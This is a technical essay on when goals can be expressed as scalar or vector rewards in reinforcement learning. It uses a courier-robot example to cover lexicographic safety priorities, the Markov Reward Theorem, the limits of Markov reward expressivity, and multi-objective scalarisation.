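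For any other tolerance, they prove that the policy eventually falls short by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 1. If the first reward is −1 for a collision that ends the trip, the return always lies between −1 and 0, so every policy satisfies the bound. Limiting the shortfall to 0.001 requires a tolerance of 0.00001. There is no such guarantee for a third objective, and the policy might keep switching between actions indefinitely.

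Their second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, with a penalty if the first gets worse. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm keeps changing the weights, so the engineers don't have to choose an exchange rate between the objectives.

Skalse and colleagues compared these algorithms with methods for constrained reinforcement learning in three simulated environments, with ten runs per algorithm in each. In a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the algorithms that learned fairly safe policies. In a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes moved the agent off course, the same algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-based algorithms earned the most reward in the grid and were about as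 safe as two of the constrained methods.

The third task was to drive through a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 per collision. All the algorithms collided about as often as a random driver, although their rewards improved. The paper calls this failing gracefully, but that description is odd if safety comes first, because a driver that hasn't learned to avoid collisions should arguably not be getting better at reaching its destination. The algorithms also guarantee safety only in the policy they converge to, not during training.

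### Exact ties and the dispute over continuity

Suppose the firm has two policies. The first has a 0.001 probability of disaster and an expected reward of 1,000. The second has a 0.0009999 probability of disaster and an expected reward of 0. Lexicographic order ranks the second higher, so the firm would give up the whole reward to prevent an average of one disaster in ten million trips. Reward would affect the choice only if the two probabilities were exactly equal.

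Nobody could measure such a difference by testing. After 200 billion trips with each policy, the standard error of the difference in disaster rates would still be as large as the difference itself. In practice, the lower-priority objective would almost never matter, and one policy would often look safer only because of noise.

If a robot can stay in the depot with no risk of a collision, Safety First requires it to stay there. A firm that sends it out has accepted some risk in return for deliveries, which suggests that its priorities aren't strict, although critics of continuity can point out that people say they would never trade a life for a faster parcel. This reasoning doesn't apply when staying in the depot is also dangerous, as it is for a robot that delivers urgent medicine. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that cases in which objectives cannot be traded off may be less common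 in practice.

The essay *VNM expected utility theory* offers a way to keep continuity without denying that some things matter far more than others. It interprets indifference in the vNM theorem as not caring enough to give up any probability of something important, given the possible outcomes. If no route could lead to a collision, the firm's utility function would depend on delivery time. Once collisions are possible, the firm counts as indifferent between a 10-minute and a 14-minute delivery, because it wouldn't accept any extra risk of a collision to save four minutes. In effect, this keeps only the first entry of Hausner's vector. The firm gets a real-valued utility function, but it needs another rule to choose the faster of two equally safe routes.

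### Thresholds and slack

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences in safety. Suppose the firm treats two policies as equally safe if their collision probabilities differ by at most 0.0001, and then chooses the one with the higher reward:

| Policy | Collision probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00090 | 10 |
| B | 0.00098 | 20 |
| C | 0.00106 | 30 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair is within the slack. But A and C differ by 0.00016, which exceeds the slack, so it prefers A to C. These preferences are circular, so a dealer could use a money pump against it.

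The firm could instead measure slack from the safest policy available, much as the learning algorithm does with actions. With all three policies available, it would keep A and B and choose B. If A became unavailable, it would keep B and C and choose C. No fixed ranking of the three can explain why losing A, which the firm wasn't going to use, would change its choice from B to C.

Rounding probabilities to the nearest 0.0001 gives a consistent ranking, but a tiny difference in probability can still outweigh any reward if the two probabilities round to different numbers, as 0.0009499 and 0.0009501 do.

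A fixed threshold also avoids circular preferences. Suppose the firm accepts any collision probability up to 0.001, ranks the acceptable policies by reward, and ranks all others below them by collision probability alone. One real number can represent this ranking. For an acceptable policy, it is e raised to the power of the reward, and for any other policy, it is minus the collision probability. But the ranking violates independence. Suppose policy D has a collision probability of 0.0008 and a reward of 10, and policy E has a probability of 0.0012 and a reward of 1,000. The firm prefers D, because E is over the threshold. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot in the depot half the time under either policy, with no risk and no reward. The probabilities fall to 0.0004 and 0.0006 and the rewards to 5 and 500, so both options are acceptable and the firm prefers the option with E.

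### Large weights

With finitely many policies, the firm can reproduce strict priorities by subtracting a large enough penalty, w, for each disaster. The two policies in the disaster example then score 1,000 − 0.001w and −0.0009999w. The second, safer policy scores higher when w is above 1,000 / 0.0000001 = 10¹⁰, which matches the lexicographic ranking. With more policies, a penalty is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in reward between any two policies divided by the smallest non-zero difference in disaster probability.

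The weighted objective also works for finding the best policy in a finite MDP if both objectives use the same discount factor below 1. Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, and both the lexicographic and the weighted objective have an optimal policy among them. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

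Without a fixed environment, the firm cannot know how large the penalty has to be. On a new street, two policies could differ even less in risk, so that a penalty of 10¹⁰ is too low. Over all lotteries, no finite penalty is enough. If a fast delivery is worth 4 points more than a slow one, a firm with a penalty of 10¹⁰ will accept any collision risk below one in 2.5 billion to get it. Herzberg shows that a single number can represent the whole ranking if it may be hyperreal, because the penalty can then be larger than every real number.

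Large penalties also make learning harder. With a penalty of 10¹⁰ and a disaster probability of 0.001, the score of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 300 million points, so a difference of 1,000 in reward is very hard to detect.

A firm with strict priorities meets the first of the five commitments because it has a complete ranking of lotteries. It does not meet the second, because no single real number represents that ranking. This rules out the third and fourth too, although each entry of the firm's utility vector is still an expected utility. If its engineers train the robot with a collision penalty of 10¹⁰, the training objective involves all the commitments missing from the firm's preferences, including an exchange rate between collisions and minutes.

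## When a utility function can be written as a sum of rewards

Suppose the courier firm's preferences over whole histories satisfy all four vNM axioms. The firm then meets the first three commitments, but the axioms don't guarantee the fourth, which is that the utility of a history is a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Splitting a utility into rewards is easy if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let h be the history up to now, t the latest transition (an observation and the action that follows it) and h·t the history h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility:

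r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trip, because every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Maximising expected total reward is then the same as maximising expected utility, and the firm needs no axiom beyond the four.

If the customer values shoes only as a pair, the robot gets a reward of 0 for the first shoe and 1 for the second, although it does the same thing both times. In general, the reward for a transition can depend on every earlier transition. Even with two possible observations and two actions, there are 4²⁰ histories of 20 steps, about a trillion. Bowling and colleagues point out that a robot or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

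The robot's policy may need the same memory. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) describe an agent that can reach a place by two routes and then chooses where to go next. Under the vNM axioms alone, the better choice can depend on which route the agent took, so a robot that sees only its current position could not tell which choice was better.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

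Bowling and colleagues looked for the extra condition on preferences that makes a Markov reward possible. They first gave Sutton's hypothesis a precise meaning, using four assumptions:

- A goal is a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. It doesn't mention the environment, which only limits the lotteries that the robot can bring about.
- The firm weakly prefers policy P to policy Q if, from some step onwards, it always weakly prefers the lottery over histories so far that P produces.
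- Maximising cumulative reward means giving each transition t a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1, then comparing policies by their expected discounted totals, again from some step onwards.
- The hypothesis is true of a goal if some r and γ rank policies exactly as the goal does.

Comparing policies "from some step onwards" works for tasks that never end, but it can leave some policies unranked. Suppose P repeatedly gains a point and then loses it, so its total alternates between 1 and 0, while Q earns half a point at the start and nothing afterwards. Neither policy stays ahead, so the firm does not rank the two, even though its ranking of lotteries over finite histories is complete.

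The extra condition concerns how a transition affects preferences about what follows it. An axiom has to be about preferences, so it can't mention utilities, but preferences between lotteries can express how large a difference in utility is. Suppose the firm prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Rearranging and halving gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C). Each side is the expected utility of a coin toss, so the firm can express the same thing as an indifference:

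½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C.

Now suppose the difference between A and B is α times the difference between C and D. Then u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C), and dividing by 1 + α turns the weights into probabilities:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

Finally, replace A and B with t·A and t·B, replace C and D with A and B, and write γ(t) for α:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

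Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a transition t before any two lotteries A and B multiplies the difference in their values by a factor, γ(t), that depends only on t. For example, suppose t is a minute's wait at a red light, γ(t) = 1, and a coin toss decides between a good delivery and a bad one. The firm then doesn't care whether the wait comes before the good delivery or the bad one.

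The Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have an expected utility representation in which the empty history has a utility of 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. In the axiom, let A be h and B the empty history. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Applying it repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

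u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Conversely, the formula implies that the utility difference between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the utility difference between A and B, as the axiom requires.

The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. The firm can double them all, but it can't add 1 to each, because that would raise the total for longer histories more than for shorter ones.

The firm's preferences also determine the discount, which engineers usually choose. If one delivery is worth 4 and two in a row are worth 7, then 7 = 4 + 4γ, so γ is 0.75. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates rewards and discounts this way from the firm's break-even gambles.

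A variable discount covers several standard objectives. A discount of 1 throughout gives total or average reward, and a constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return. Setting the discount to 0 at the end of each trip makes each trip a separate episode.

### Related axioms

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a fixed discount is too restrictive. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the high path 50 and staying on the middle path 0, and he also assigns utilities to four routes with jumps. If the designer fixes the discount at 0.9 and chooses rewards that fit the best behaviour, staying high gets a value of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their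 order. If there is only one state per path, no fixed discount below 1 fits all the utilities.

Pitis adds three conditions to the vNM axioms. The most important, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for later steps the same way just before and just after it acts. The resulting utility is again a reward plus discounted future utility, but the discount factor can be above 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. The limit of 1 in the Markov Reward Theorem is therefore an additional restriction.

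Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula from one axiom, memorylessness. Under their 2022 version of the axiom, which has no exception for terminal events, putting the same trajectory before two lotteries never changes which one the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues state that, given the vNM axioms, this axiom is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with any non-negative discount. Their proof works only for a positive discount, though, because a discount of 0 makes the agent indifferent between all continuations.

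A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom, additivity, which allows the same change of beginning inside one branch of a lottery. To see its effect, consider a coin toss between h and the empty history ε. The firm is indifferent to which side of the coin gives h:

½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h.

Additivity allows t to be put in front of the first branch on each side:

½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h.

If m(t) is the factor by which t multiplies the value of what follows, additivity requires that r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) must be 1 whenever u(h) isn't 0. A firm that discounts therefore violates additivity. But it can move the discounting into its model of the environment, since a 1% chance that the trip ends at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

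The strongest axiom in the paper, path-obliviousness, implies that a trajectory's utility is φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ. The axiom suits games such as chess, where only the result matters.

| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
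| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

### Delivering exactly one coffee

Suppose a customer wants exactly one coffee. The first delivery is worth +1 and the second −1, so one coffee has utility 1 and two have utility 0. These preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, since the firm can rank all lotteries over histories by expected utility.

If the Markov Reward Theorem applied, a delivery d would have reward r(d) = 1, and two deliveries would have utility 1 + γ(d) × 1. For that to equal 0, γ(d) would have to be −1, which the theorem doesn't allow. The firm prefers one coffee to none before any delivery, but after a delivery it prefers not to get another. A positive discount can't reverse a preference in this way.

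Allowing negative discounts wouldn't help much. With a discount of −1, two coffees would be worth 0 and three would be worth 1 − 0 = 1, so the firm would want a third coffee to cancel the loss from the second. A discount of 0 also fails, because the robot would ignore everything after the first delivery and have no reason to stop.

Adding a counter to the state fixes the problem, and it needs only three values: no coffees, one coffee, and two or more. The reward is +1 when the counter goes from none to one, −1 when it goes from one to two, and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 1. This reward is Markov because the latest transition includes the counter.

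If only the firm can see the counter, perhaps in its ordering system, the firm can still send the right rewards. But the robot would receive +1 for one delivery and −1 for another that looked identical to it, and without a memory of its own it couldn't tell when to stop.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from tasks instead of axioms. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing a Markov reward function. The environment has finitely many states, and its states, transitions and discount are fixed in advance. They consider three kinds of task:

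- A set of acceptable policies.
- A partial ordering of policies, in which Alice might call some great, some good and some bad.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.

The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest expected return from the start state. Under a looser standard, their returns can differ, as long as each acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

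Each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Some of these depend on states that the robot never reaches. Suppose the firm accepts only a policy that stays on the north bank of the river and would keep right on the south bank. A policy that also stays on the north bank, but would keep left on the south bank, earns the same rewards, so no Markov reward can make only the first policy acceptable.

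The other type is more interesting. Suppose a robot alternates between two streets and can keep left or right in each. The firm accepts the policies left–right and right–left, but not left–left or right–right. A policy's return is the sum of what it earns in each street, so

V(left–right) + V(right–left) = V(left–left) + V(right–right).

If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest return, the other two must tie with them. The looser standard also fails, because the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the other two. Abel and colleagues show that Alice can't fix this by choosing a different discount or different transitions. A more natural example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, no matter which direction.

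If the firm accepts every policy except right–right, the same equation means that the three acceptable policies cannot tie unless right–right ties with them. But a reward for keeping left meets the looser standard, because it ranks right–right last.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function whenever there is one. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has three steps:

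1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. Multiplying these figures by the rewards and adding them up gives the expected return, so returns are linear in the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Use linear programming to find rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat the fringe by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

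Checking the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one passes through the fringe, so if the acceptable policies outperform the fringe, they also outperform every other unacceptable policy.

The algorithms run in polynomial time, but the description of the task can be enormous. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, so Alice could hardly rank them all. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which probably rules out any efficient algorithm. A task may also be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them, so Alice may need to know which street map Bob will face before she writes the reward.

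To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward under the looser standard. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't rare, but people don't choose tasks at random, so it is weak evidence of how often a real designer would meet one.

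A second experiment used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, steering away from the fire and relying on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard learning method, quickly found one of them when it used the algorithm's rewards. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. One would expect this result, since the algorithm had derived its rewards from the acceptable policies.

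Abel and colleagues hoped for a precise description of which tasks are inexpressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for expressing a set of acceptable policies, but leaves general preferences between policies or trajectories to future work.

### What the counterexamples violate

Bowling and colleagues find a different fault in each type of counterexample. The counterexample with the unreachable bank violates their assumption about policies. Both policies produce the same histories, so a firm whose goal is about histories must be indifferent between them. This seems right, unless the firm cares what the robot would do in a situation that never arises. A firm that cares about this probably thinks the situation might arise, and its model of the environment should include that chance.

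The street counterexample violates temporal γ-indifference. The firm prefers to keep right in the second street if it kept left in the first, and to keep left if it kept right. A non-negative discount can weaken or remove a preference about the second street but can't reverse it, so no preference about the second street on its own fits both cases.

Adding one bit to the state to record which side the robot last took makes a suitable reward possible, much as the coffee counter did. A reward machine generalizes this approach, using a small finite-state machine that changes state as events happen and determines the next reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express an ordering like the one in the street example and Markov rewards can't. Formulas in linear temporal logic, which describe what must happen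 over time, can express it too. The paper also proves that Markov rewards can express some orderings that temporal logic can't, so replacing rewards with logic would make some goals inexpressible.

### The cost of enlarging the state

Pitis describes a general way to build a larger state. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. For the coffee goal, this merges all histories with the same counter value, so the state contains no unnecessary information.

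Adding counters to the state can still produce a very large number of states. If ten customers each want exactly one coffee, the counters have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and each street corner becomes that many states. A learning algorithm that treats these states separately has to relearn the same streets for each combination. Some goals need infinitely many states. For example, a robot that must end up with equally many deliveries on each side of the river has to track the difference, which has no upper limit.

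In the extreme case, the state records the entire history. The history-dependent reward u(h·t) − u(h) then depends only on the latest transition, since the state before it is h and the state after it is h·t. Every utility function over finite histories therefore has a Markov reward for some choice of state. It is only interesting to ask whether a goal has a Markov reward if something limits the choice of state, such as the robot's sensors or memory.

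### Rewards that fit only the best policy

If the firm cares only about the best policy, it can get a Markov reward much more easily by rewarding the robot for following a chosen policy, as in the recipe for the robot driving in circles. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a reward of +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other.

The designer has to know the right action in every state beforehand, so the robot only has to work out how to copy it. The reward also treats all mistakes alike. Waiting a second too long at a kerb lowers the reward by 2 points, the same as driving into a pedestrian.

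Pitis offers a better reward of this kind. For any fixed discount γ below 1, there is exactly one reward function whose optimal values match the agent's true utilities. The reward for an action is the true utility of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus γ times the expected true utility of acting optimally from the next state. If the robot makes a single mistake and then behaves perfectly, this reward penalises the mistake correctly. After several mistakes it can be wrong, which is why the high and middle paths were in the wrong order in the cliff example. Since trained robots rarely find the optimal policy, a reward that ranks only the best behaviour correctly may be a poor guide for choosing between two flawed robots.

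### Whether the hypothesis is settled

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards holds if and only if preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference. Their theorem proves this for rankings of lotteries over histories, but "only if" is too strong for rankings of policies. Suppose a firm's utility is a sum of Markov rewards minus the square of the number of steps. Temporal γ-indifference fails because the penalty added by an extra step depends on how many steps follow it. But the firm always compares policies after the same number of steps, so the penalty is the same for every policy, and ranking policies by the Markov rewards alone gives the firm's ranking.

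The assumption that goals are preferences over histories can also be disputed. Pitis objects that a trajectory shows only what happened, while people also judge decisions by what could have happened. Suppose two robots cross a road safely, but one had a 10% chance of being hit. It is unclear whether their trajectories should count as equally good. He prefers to start from preferences over "prospects", which pair a starting state with a policy and are compared before any risk is resolved. He repeats the objection in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), where he doubts that preferences over trajectories would satisfy independence without further assumptions.

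A firm that ranks lotteries over histories can already count the risk against the careless robot's policy, because that policy has a 10% chance of producing a history with a crash. Pitis's objection matters only if the firm also thinks a safe crossing is worse for having been risky, much as the person in the Allais example may regret turning down a certain fortune. Preferences over prospects can express this, but they are harder to ask people about. A robot only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, so to compare prospects with different starting points, Pitis has to imagine choosing between them from behind a veil of ignorance.

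Evidence that people violate the vNM axioms doesn't refute the theorem. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. As with the Allais choices, this explains violations that are mistakes, but not those of people who reject an axiom after careful thought. Goals with constraints or penalties for risk can also violate the axioms. Pitis shows that combining Markov objectives with different discount rates generally requires a non-Markov reward.

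*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* therefore doesn't fully settle Sutton's claim about all goals, because the answer depends on what the state may include. If the state is fixed in advance and rewards must be Markov, the claim is false, and wanting exactly one coffee is a counterexample. If the state may include anything, the claim is true of every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms, but it adds almost nothing to those axioms. Firms with gaps in their preferences or strict priorities are exceptions in both cases, because adding a counter to the state doesn't supply a missing comparison or an exchange rate between collisions and minutes.

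## Vector rewards and how a policy is chosen from them

A courier firm can also give the robot a separate number for each objective. This drops the fifth commitment, a single number per step, but the firm still needs a way to choose between policies.

### A reward for each objective

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls an MDP with a vector reward a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP).

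Suppose the firm has customers on both banks of a river and counts the deliveries to each bank separately. Every morning the robot chooses one of three rounds at the depot:

| Round | Deliveries north | Deliveries south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge | 4 | 4 |

The robot makes fewer deliveries on the bridge round because it loses time crossing the river. A deterministic policy always chooses the same round, so without discounting, the three deterministic policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

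Evaluating a policy with a vector reward is no harder in principle than with a scalar one, because vectors add component by component. The first component of the expected return is the expected number of northern deliveries. A standard algorithm can calculate it as if it were the only reward, then do the same for southern deliveries.

Standard algorithms improve a policy by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest value. At the depot, the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None Pareto-dominates another, so the algorithm needs a further rule to choose among them, usually a function that turns each vector into one number.

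### What a weighted sum cannot find

The simplest rule is linear. The firm picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and scores each round as w × north + (1 − w) × south. The north round scores 10w, the south round 10(1 − w) and the bridge round 4. For any w, either the north or the south round scores at least 5, so no weight selects the bridge round. A mixture of the north and south rounds beats it on average, just as a mixture of two other routes beat the park route in the complete class theorem example.

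The weight also gives the firm very coarse control. The robot goes south every day at a weight of 0.49 and north every day at 0.51. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that doubling the weight on a power plant's output won't necessarily double the output.

Linear scoring is convenient because a weighted sum of returns is the return of a weighted sum of rewards, so the engineers can apply the weights at each step and then use any ordinary algorithm. Nonlinear functions don't allow this. Suppose the firm judges itself by the bank it serves worse, so that x northern and y southern deliveries have a utility of min(x, y). The bridge round then has a utility of 4, and the other two have a utility of 0. But a single delivery scores min(1, 0) or min(0, 1), both of which are 0, so adding up the scores of separate deliveries gives 0 for every round.

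### Scalarising before or after averaging

With a nonlinear utility function, the firm also has to decide when to apply it. It can score each day's return and then average the scores, which Hayes and colleagues call expected scalarised returns. Or it can average the returns and then score the average, which they call scalarised expected returns. The order makes no difference to a linear function, but it makes a large difference to min(x, y) if the robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between north and south:

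| Policy | Score each day, then average | Average the days, then score |
|---|---|---|
| North round | 0 | 0 |
| South round | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge round | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin, north or south | 0 | 5 |

The coin flip leaves one bank with nothing each day, so the average score is 0. But the average return is (5, 5), which scores 5.

Whether to score or average first depends on who benefits and when. Hayes and colleagues use the example of medical treatment, where patients care about the results of their own treatment, not the average over all patients, so scoring comes first. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year can average first and accept an occasional traffic jam. The courier firm should score each day if its customers need their parcels that day, and average first if it has promised the two banks equal service over the long run.

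Scoring each day's return gives every history a utility. The firm then ranks policies by expected utility and satisfies all four vNM axioms. What it generally loses is the Markov reward. Suppose the robot chooses its deliveries one at a time, and its state records only where it is. Another southern delivery raises min(x, y) by 1 if the south is behind and by 0 if it isn't, so no fixed reward for a southern delivery is correct. If the state also includes the difference between the two totals, a reward of 1 for each delivery to the bank that is behind solves the problem. (With only the three rounds to choose from, the firm could simply pay 4 for choosing the bridge round and nothing for the others, but it would have to work out what each round was worth beforehand.)

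Averaging first gives up more. Every policy still gets a real number, so the ranking is complete, but the number isn't an expected utility. The north and south rounds are equally good, at 0, so independence requires a fair coin between them to be exactly as good as going south for certain. Instead, the coin is better than both. Adding past deliveries to the state can't fix this, because the coin's expected return is halfway between those of the two rounds under any reward for what happens on a round.

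A firm that averages before scoring also has to stick to its plan. Once the coin has sent the robot north, the north round on its own scores 0 and the bridge round scores 4, so a firm that reconsidered at that point would call the robot back. If it did this every day, it would score 4 instead of 5. People with the Allais preferences face the same difficulty after the coin lands.

One solution is to treat a whole year as the outcome. If a coin toss chooses the bank each day for 250 days, the bank with fewer deliveries gets about 4.75 a day on average, while alternating between north and south gives each bank exactly 5. Applying min(x, y) to the year's totals is ordinary expected utility and leads to almost the same choices as averaging first.

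### Which rankings a scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, established exactly which multi-objective tasks fit a scalar Markov reward. They consider any rule that ranks all policies, including randomised ones, by looking only at their expected returns on the various objectives. A scalar reward expresses the rule if it ranks every policy the same way in the same environment, with the same states and discount factor. Their theorem is that if any scalar Markov reward R does this, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does it too:

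R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

So the only multi-objective rankings that a scalar Markov reward can express are linear ones. (Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people.)

The proof starts by listing how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Every expected return is a linear function of this list. If two policies have the same expected return on all the original objectives, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return under R. Randomised policies allow small changes to the list in every direction that the environment permits, so any change that preserves all the original returns also preserves the return under R. Because the return under R is linear, it must then be a weighted sum of the original returns, plus a constant that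 doesn't affect the ranking.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, with later ones breaking ties | All the objectives that policies can affect rank them identically or in exact reverse |
| Worst objective | By the lowest of the expected returns | The same objective is lowest for every policy |
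| Targets met | By how many objectives reach their targets | Every policy meets the same targets |
| Constrained | By the second objective if the first reaches its target, otherwise by the first | The objectives rank policies identically, every policy meets the target, or none exceeds it |

They suggest, as an intuition for these results, that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. That explains the case where the firm scores each day's return, but their theorem is about expected returns, and with discounting, a randomised policy that ignores the past can match the expected returns of any other policy. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that score returns before averaging. For example, the fair coin has the same expected return as a round that reliably made five deliveries on each bank, but the firm that scores each day values the coin at 0 and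 the round at 5.

Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a demanding standard. If the firm only wants the bridge round to rank first, it can reward choosing that round. But no Markov reward makes the fair coin the only best policy, because going north every day or south every day would score just as well. Skalse and Abate prefer the demanding standard because training usually produces flawed policies, and the reward has to rank those too.

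### Learning one policy or several

If the firm knows its utility function before training and doesn't expect it to change, it can use a single-policy algorithm, which looks for the one policy with the highest utility. Otherwise it needs a multi-policy algorithm, which returns a set of policies to choose from later.

The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates. A coverage set can be smaller, because it only has to include one best policy for each utility function the firm might have. A convex coverage set only has to do so for linear utility functions. Among the deterministic policies, all three rounds are on the Pareto front, but the north and south rounds alone form a convex coverage set.

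If the firm allows randomised policies, the front becomes the whole line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which contains infinitely many policies. The bridge round is no longer on the front, because the fair coin dominates it. The convex coverage set still has just two members, and every point on the line is a mixture of them. Hayes and colleagues note that, with randomisation, a convex coverage set is therefore enough to construct a best policy for any utility function that increases with each objective.

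This works only if the firm averages first, since Hayes and colleagues define these sets by the utility of expected returns. If the firm instead applies min(x, y) to each day's deliveries, its best policy would be missing from both the convex coverage set and the randomised front. The firm has to decide whether to score or average first before it discards any policies. It also has to decide whether randomising is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

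Who makes the final choice, and when, depends on what people know at the start:

- A wind farm's operators want more power but also less wear on the turbines, and they don't yet understand how wear translates into maintenance costs. They can train a set of policies now, and write down a utility function once they know more. The function then selects the policy.
- The people who live and work around a reservoir disagree about floods, irrigation and electricity. A council or government can look at the trained policies and pick one without ever writing down a utility function.
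- If the users' preferences are already known, the algorithm can apply them during training and return a single policy.

It is hard to choose from a long list of policies. Hayes and colleagues describe a method that fits a utility function to the user's comparisons between pairs of policies. This moves the single score from training to policy selection.

Choosing late can improve the resulting policies as well as the procedure. One research group used a scalar reward to train an acceptable controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. A later study of the same task tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the policies it produced were better than the original ones.

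### Experiments with multi-objective algorithms

Averaging first causes trouble for algorithms that choose actions one state at a time. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied this in a tiny environment called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B with a cargo, then returns with the payment. It has three ways to make each trip:

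| Start | Method | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1 | 12 |
| A | Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |
| B | Indirect | 1 | 10 |
| B | Direct | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |

The goal is to spend as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of missions. The best of the nine deterministic policies is to fly directly to B and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

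Ding and colleagues first tested a version of Q-learning that estimates a vector for each action. It found the best policy in only 1 of 20 runs, each with 20,000 practice missions. In 13 runs it chose the reverse order, indirect then direct, which also succeeds in 90% of missions but takes 19.9 units of time.

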